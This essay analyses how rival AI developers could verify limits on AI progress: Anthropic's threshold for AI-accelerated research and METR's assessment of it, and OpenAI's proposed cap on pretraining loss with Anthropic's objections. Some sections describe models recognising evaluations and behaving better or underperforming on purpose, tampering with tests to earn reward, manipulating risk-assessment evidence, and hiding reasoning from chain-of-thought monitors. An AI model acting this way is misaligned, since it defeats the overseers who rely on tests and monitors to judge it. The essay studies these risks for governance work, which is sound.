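Outside researchers already do some of this counting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much computing capacity OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each use. Its figures combine research, training and serving customers, so they do not show the size of any particular training run. Even these totals involve guesswork. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimated that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI computing capacity, and assumed as a first guess that their AI labs use about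 half of it. It also concluded that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world total, so inspectors would have to account for a great deal of hardware elsewhere.

If a small developer has too few chips to perform 10^26 operations in a year, a chip count is enough to show that it has not crossed that line on its own hardware. A chip count is much less useful for a large developer. At the speed in the earlier example, a company with a million chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, so a rival that knew exactly how many chips the company owned still could not tell whether it had done so.

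Inspectors with access to the data centre could find out. If the limit applied to a company's total research computing, they would not have to identify individual training runs, but they would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

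## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do, so since 2023 the leading developers have also adopted safety policies with thresholds based on ability. In these policies, a company describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it will apply to any model that has it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It hoped that rivals would copy the idea and that companies and governments could use shared thresholds as a signal to act.

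One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which could be the start of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic set this threshold, judges whether it has crossed it, and has revised it several times. In November 2026, the company told prospective shareholders that it had crossed the threshold.

### How the promise to halt became conditional

Semafor reported that Anthropic's early policy was to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. The promise always had limits. If a model needed stronger safeguards before they were ready, a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic could also rewrite the policy at any time, and had warned that it might weaken key commitments if other developers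 did not make similar ones.

Anthropic did so in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, also gives as reasons that the capability thresholds had turned out blurrier than expected and that one company could hardly meet the highest safety requirements alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

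The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how the research threshold changed over the same period.

| Version | Threshold for AI research | Promise to halt |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0, September 2023** | None specifically for research | Stop if safeguards fall behind |
| **2.0, October 2024** | AI that can significantly advance AI development | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
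| **2.1, March 2025** | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress | As before |
| **3.0, February 2026** | Doubling the pace of progress | Delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
| **3.4, July 2026** | Doubling the pace in a way likely to cause further acceleration | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic now explains its position as a response to a collective action problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is one kind. If one developer paused and the rest did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

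The current policy promises that Anthropic will delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make the same argument about its own model. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

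Under the second promise, Anthropic would act like a player in a stag hunt, who cooperates once confident that the others will. The promise's usefulness depends on the available evidence, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. If every developer adopted the same terms, they might all hold back together, or they might all carry on because each was waiting for proof that the others were holding back.

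OpenAI and Google wrote similar escape clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* was stricter as written. Its "Critical" level for self-improvement included AI that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it could relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. Google presented the framework's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

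### What counts as doubling

Anthropic can meet its current threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".

The second route has three conditions. First, the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, the doubling must plausibly be "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" and not to factors such as more staff or more chips. Third, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

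Doubling the pace of progress here means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally uses three times as much computation each year and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain. To achieve that in one year while computation still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of normal improvement. AI that speeds up only the search for better methods would therefore have to triple the pace of that search to double the pace of progress.

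Making each researcher twice as productive is a much lower bar. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluator METR, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Applying standard economic models and assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the average researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, the pace of AI progress may not have doubled, because a laboratory may also be short of chips or good ideas.

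Anthropic has had trouble settling the definition and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April 2026 it clarified the doubling language after readers questioned it, and in July it ruled out a further case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, and AI has restored the former pace. AI has then doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might simply continue at the same rate. This is a reasonable way to pick out runaway acceleration, but a rival would find it hard to accept in an agreement, because the developer that the threshold was supposed to restrain had narrowed it by itself.

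### Two statements in two days

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a document describing its business and its risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic stated that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

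Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, describes the new model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

These statements are compatible, because the card is about one model, while the filing is about the company's pace across several, including some it had not yet built. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so the company can cross the threshold before any model does. Zinner points out that this makes sense because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. A company that waited for the trend would make its safety decisions too late. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that it once failed to notice a significant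 acceleration until afterwards.

An expected acceleration of AI research is much harder to check than an observed one. According to Zinner, the filing gives no size or date for the expected speedup and does not identify the models that are supposed to produce it.

### What crossing the line required

Anthropic's plans for this threshold are mostly for work to do while development continues, including ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic also wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious conduct by staff or AI systems. It aims to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a version of that goal on 6 October, five weeks before it announced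 that it had crossed the threshold.

The same policy recommends more demanding standards for the whole industry. Under these, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a top-tier state could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe, and that even its own chief executive could not bypass the rules on their use. Anthropic has not committed to meeting these standards alone.

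The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the research threshold. The same definition determines when Anthropic must send a heavily redacted risk report to an outside reviewer. It is unclear how the definition applies now, because it covers models, while Anthropic crossed the threshold because of its pace. If Mythos 5.2 is not highly capable, the duties may start only with a successor. The duties could start earlier, since the first promise to delay also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only with clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

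On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But keeping a model from customers does not prevent the company's own researchers from using it to build the next one, which is the activity the threshold concerns.

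Anthropic probably found it easier to announce that it had crossed the threshold because doing so did not trigger an automatic halt. Companies selling shares can get into legal trouble for hiding risks, and this disclosure did Anthropic little harm. If the announcement had obliged it to stop, Anthropic would have had an incentive not to make it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. Even if both are scrupulous, a rival would have little reason to let them judge when Anthropic must stop.

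### METR's assessment

METR had already questioned Anthropic's judgement of this threshold. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models were doing so well on the company's research tests in February 2026 that the tests could do little to rule out that they had reached the threshold, and Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support that conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

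For a much closer look, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for information. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

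The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on this index before and after October 2025. Outsiders usually have to date a model by its release, but METR also knew when each model, including those never released, became available to most of Anthropic's staff. This information mattered because someone looking only at the public models could still argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

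METR estimated that the scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier progress might have looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

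The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life".

These figures are not enough to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, or 0.72, the pace without AI would have been 1.18. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is short of the doubling the policy requires. But this is only one way to divide the credit, and an estimate at the top of METR's range would give a different answer.

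METR's staff disagreed about what the evidence showed. Brinsa reported that most of those who worked on the assessment endorsed the figure of about two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

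That review also found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reported that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included an admission that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below the threshold.

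### What a rival could learn

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers go faster.

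This is a serious difficulty for any agreement, because the evidence most likely to convince a rival is also the most useful to it. OpenAI or a Chinese developer could learn from the report that Anthropic had sped up and that extra computing power was not the reason, but would have to trust METR on the rest. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. METR also described much of the hidden evidence as open to more than one interpretation, so a rival that saw everything might still disagree with METR's conclusions.

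Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities research and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. A rival would want to know that split before agreeing to any limit on capabilities research.

The rival would also need to trust METR. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. An agreement could remove that worry by guaranteeing inspectors access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, so it could in principle apply one method to several rivals.

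Even then, it might report too late. METR's view that Anthropic could have crossed the line by 15 July became public on 5 November, almost four months later. A developer moving at twice the old pace makes more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. By then, a cheater might be so far ahead that detection would be a weak deterrent. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has committed to, could shorten the delay if they are free to raise the alarm themselves.

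METR's report also showed how fast Anthropic was moving, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, such information often makes teams more reckless. Evidence that Anthropic was keeping to a limit would have been more reassuring, but the report could not provide it because Anthropic had not accepted a limit.

The threshold of 2 falls well inside METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests involved a similar problem, because the uncertainty in each reading was large compared with the alleged breaches. Seismologists could calibrate their formula against explosions of known yield, but nobody has an AI laboratory with a known acceleration to calibrate against. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of tasks that its best models fail.

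### Models that recognise tests

Another weakness of any threshold based on a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise that it is being tested. Models sometimes voice this suspicion during alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves well when it has an opportunity not to. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly if the test is for dangerous abilities.

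A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it acted on that suspicion. But suppose a model misbehaves in one case out of 100 when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, 1,000 tests would reveal about ten instances of misbehaviour. If it was suspicious in 95% of them, only 50 would be informative, and the evaluators would probably see no misbehaviour. They would need 20 times as many tests to learn as much. How misleading the results are depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it is just as suspicious then, it will usually behave well then too.

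Anthropic's research threshold is less exposed to this problem than most thresholds because it concerns the company's overall progress, which researchers can judge partly from training records. It is still partly exposed because the evidence includes benchmark scores, and AI systems increasingly help to analyse the rest. Kwa noted that Claude had checked the calculations about Anthropic's researchers, but no second human had. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI at this level of ability might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that evaluators should consider whether it has manipulated the evidence.

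### The case for a line based on ability

A capability threshold has the advantage of being based on what people fear, which is what an AI can do. Finding a more efficient method, training a small model on a larger one's answers, or moving computation from training to use can all weaken a limit on training compute, but they don't get a developer under a capability threshold if the AI can still do the same things. A capability threshold also spares developers whose models are large but harmless.

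Research acceleration is a particularly good ability to watch because once AI speeds up AI research enough, models that help with weapons or sabotage could arrive very quickly. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its threshold. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, even a roughly accurate warning would be very useful.

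Rivals might find it easier to settle on "double" because it is a round number, but no visible event marks the day a company reaches it. Replacing every human researcher would be more conspicuous, as Schelling recommended, but the danger could be well advanced by then. Developers who want to act in time have to rely on forecasts, and Anthropic's forecasts are among the evidence it would not let METR publish. Mowshowitz, repeating a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, thinks Congress should subpoena the forecasts.

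## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

Developers could avoid some of the trouble with ability tests by limiting something they already record in every training run. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based on log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on another limit and milestone, so development would advance in steps.

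Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a monitor, usually another AI system, reads it for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, partly because models will more often detect when they are being tested or trained.

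It may be hard to tell when developers have reached such a milestone. Commenting on Davidmanheim's forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a company that wanted to resume would be tempted to declare a weak method good enough. Pachocki did not name anyone to settle such disputes, and three OpenAI employees said after the post appeared that it was not a specific proposal.

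### From probabilities to a loss

If a model gives the tokens that actually come next in an unseen text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that is 0.2, the token contributes 1.61 to the sum. A more predictable token, with a probability of 0.8, contributes only 0.22. The average of the two, *L*, is about 0.92, and perplexity is *e* to the power of *L*, or 2.5. The model was therefore as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among two and a half tokens.

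Pachocki chose this measure because a good predictor is also a good compressor. A token that a model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one it gives 1/8 takes three, so the same text fits in a smaller file when the model has a lower loss. In Pachocki's view, a model's intelligence comes from training a better compressor, and most other techniques only make use of that intelligence.

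Loss also has practical advantages as a limit. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and unlike a benchmark, it doesn't run out of hard questions. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and they can watch it fall during a training run and stop at the limit.

Pachocki also conceded four weaknesses. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists them: losses are hard to compare across companies, a loss is not tied to any particular test that developers could act on, it does not capture advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

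A drop in loss is hard to interpret because the lowest possible loss is unknown. It cannot be zero, since some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. If the lowest possible loss on some text is 0.60, a developer that goes from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same drop removes only a twentieth. Equal drops in loss may therefore bring very different gains in ability.

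### The fall in 2026

OpenAI published scores for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026). 机器之心 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761 and an unreleased model scored 0.732.

Most of this improvement is recent. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the released models' scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

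Pachocki extrapolated from recent progress to predict that "further transformative capabilities" will appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take roughly a year and a half. Rivals that want to agree on a limit above this range may therefore have very little time.

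Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. The range is an informed guess about where the danger might begin, and rivals could easily disagree with it. It includes a loss of 0.693, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2. Such a round number might serve as what Schelling called a focal point, but it depends on which text OpenAI chose and how OpenAI divides that text into tokens, so it can't be carried over to another company's scale.

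Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), but thought it possible because OpenAI had admitted that the set of test text was small. A small set may not represent text in general. But every model was tested on the same text, so an unlucky choice would have affected all of them and would not easily produce a sudden change in 2026.

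OpenAI may also have changed tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. The change could hide some of the progress between those two models, but it would not explain a fall that began two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

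A stronger objection is that recent models train with more emphasis on programming, so they could get much better at predicting code without improving as much on other text. Researchers commonly report perplexity on a single body of text, but a model's score on one kind of text may not carry over to others. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023) therefore built Paloma, a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code.

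Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models, using web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. Scores on the three correlated strongly, and Ivanov concluded that using code probably did not matter much. This supports the measure in general but does not rule out that OpenAI changed its training data in early 2026. Anthropic's losses, measured on different data, also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, which is some evidence that the acceleration is real.

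If the jump is real, it is odd that broader measures of ability did not jump too. METR found no matching break in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at greater length. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of these tokens at some times and from better pretraining at others. An index based on tests where models can write as much as they need could then rise steadily. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and presented it only as a possible explanation.

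Forum user gw (2026) offered a more mundane explanation of the curve in *gw's Shortform*. gw pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may simply have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of research and used computing power it already had. If so, the recent rate might not last, and using it to predict when OpenAI will reach 0.70 would be a mistake.

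### Why two companies' scores differ

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, in the article where Kaplan replied to Pachocki. Its first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model had 0.225 that November. The loss therefore fell by about 0.020 a year between the first two models and about 0.043 a year between the last two. Comparing a released model with an unreleased one probably exaggerates the acceleration, since Anthropic had Mythos Preview before April. Even without correcting for this, the acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's. METR thought the difference was partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

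If a treaty set the limit at 0.70 and each company used its own figures, Claude 1 would have crossed it by a wide margin in 2023, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still be legal. Anthropic's first model was obviously not better than OpenAI's latest one. The figures aren't comparable because the two companies scored their models on different text and divide text into tokens differently.

Suppose two companies' models read the same passage. One company's tokenizer divides it into 200 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 1.0 per token. The other company's tokenizer divides it into 250 shorter tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.8 per token. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predicted the passage equally well. But a minimum loss of 0.9 per token would allow the first model and ban the second.

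Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Davidmanheim objected that a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the line than they are. The OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. Davidmanheim still thought that a good-faith proposal would not leave rivals to explain why the rule needed adjusting to be fair.

The adjustment divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the passage. A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds roughly one letter of English. If the passage has 1,000 bytes, both models have a loss of 0.2 per byte, however their tokenizers split the text. It also prevents a developer from raising its reported loss just by switching to longer tokens.

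Rivals would still have to use the same text. OpenAI's private code is a poor choice because OpenAI's models may be adapted to its programmers' habits, and OpenAI would have to show the code to competitors or ask them to trust its results. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily put together a shared set of texts. It should cover several kinds of writing, and the tester could limit it to text written after the models' training data ends, as Ivanov did.

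The test set also has to stay secret, because a developer under a limit on loss would want a bad score and could train its model to predict the test text poorly if it knew what the text was. Developers usually hide test questions for the opposite reason, to stop a model from learning the answers and getting an undeservedly good score.

A rival cannot measure the loss from outside either. Companies usually sell models that have been through post-training, so an auditor would need access to the pretrained version inside the company. The auditor would also have to make sure that the company was not hiding a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who might be able to do this.

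### Gains that the loss does not show

Kaplan praised Pachocki for publishing the data and called loss an excellent research tool. He objected to using it alone as a limit, first because it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. He cited evidence from both companies' models. The scores in the table are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reported them.

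| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.279 | 130 |
| **Claude 3.6 Sonnet** | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that a limit on loss would have caught GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

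OpenAI's history supports this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period through post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to push loss more than slightly below GPT-4's, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 but very little of the other progress.

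Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Using data on the 19 open-weight models, Ivanov fitted an equation that predicted each model's capability score from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

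If frontier developers' models behave similarly, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months under a limit. It could take less, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would move their researchers and chips to post-training. Ivanov was unsure that the result would carry over, particularly if pretraining stopped improving altogether. Halving the speed might still be worthwhile, and a pacing agreement does not have to do more than that, but the limit would not keep models' abilities below any fixed level.

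Larsen and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. That AI could probably find ways to build still more capable systems without crossing the limit.

### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could raise their measured loss without making their finished models weaker. They could do this through the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model's weights. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the final loss. A company could lower the rate less and record a higher loss, and reinforcement learning might still make the finished model just as capable.

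A company could also give its model additional goals during pretraining, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format. It might switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in stages instead of predicting one token at a time. The usual loss would then no longer be a natural measure. Some of these changes have legitimate uses, so it would be hard to prove that a developer was cheating.

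Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but if it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, a single such token in the test makes its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a developer would not need such an extreme change. If a model gives one token in 500 a probability of one in a million, its average loss rises by about 0.026, which is more than the difference between 0.68 and 0.70.

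Kaplan thought a high loss would do a developer almost no harm, because customers and employees never use the pretrained model's predictions directly. To get a low score on a broad test of ability, by contrast, a company has to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This is a fair point about incentives, but a model that recognises a broad test might do badly on purpose. A model probably has much less reason to suspect a test when it is predicting ordinary text.

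People disagree about how serious the problem is. Stein-Perlman thought a developer could surely raise the loss while hardly hurting the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could trivially sabotage a score on a particular set of text, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

Auditors could read the training code and data to look for tricks. They could also train the model further to bring out any ability the company had concealed, then measure the loss again. Larsen and colleagues think this might work, but they are not sure auditors could always tell what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words. The parties would need a neutral body to rule on such cases, and would have to revise the rules as training methods changed.

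### Whether the limit encourages riskier training

Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would make models less safe by encouraging developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. They could start with a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and train it much more intensively on tasks. They could even include ordinary next-token prediction in the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

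A model can learn to do whatever earns a high score, even if its developer intended something else. For instance, a model rewarded for writing code that passes certain tests might learn to tamper with the tests. Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks and training environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. More intensive training gives a model more opportunity to exploit each flaw.

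Kaplan also compared four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan believes that more capable pretrained models learn more general lessons from training in good behaviour.

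He called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 seemed the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The four scores suggest that better pretraining may make a model safer, which is a reason to doubt a limit. But they reveal little about the harm from additional reinforcement learning, which was his worry. To measure that, Anthropic would have to give the same pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and see whether the more heavily trained versions misbehaved more.

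OpenAI worries that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. Its researchers found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss any bad intentions that a model did not need to write down. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan acknowledged this and added that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he expected better pretraining to improve the monitors too, and judged it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unchecked.

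Neither company has shown which danger is greater. But the objection matters for an agreement even if Kaplan has overestimated the risk from reinforcement learning, because rivals who limit one stage of training will put more effort into the other. They should at least monitor both.

Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning while developers also tracked the finished model's overall ability, how well it could evade monitoring, how much AI was speeding up AI research, and how involved people remained in that research. Lorica would give the work done by AI and the quality of monitoring at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

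Kaplan's combination would catch o3 as well as GPT-4.5, and a developer would find it harder to game every measure at once. But it would also have the problems of each measure. Anthropic and METR could not settle how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, even with access to internal data. Rivals would also have to decide what to do when the measures gave different results. False alarms would be more frequent if any one measure could trigger a stop, but if a stop required all of them, a developer could keep going by gaming just one. The combination may be better for judging a company's progress than for setting a line whose breach everyone would recognise.

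### Progress that builds up behind the limit

A limit on finished models, whatever measure the parties choose, leaves developers free to keep looking for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused progress an overhang. A developer can use that progress quickly once the limit ends, or as soon as it decides to cheat. A spy or a departing employee could also pass the methods to a rival that never joined the agreement.

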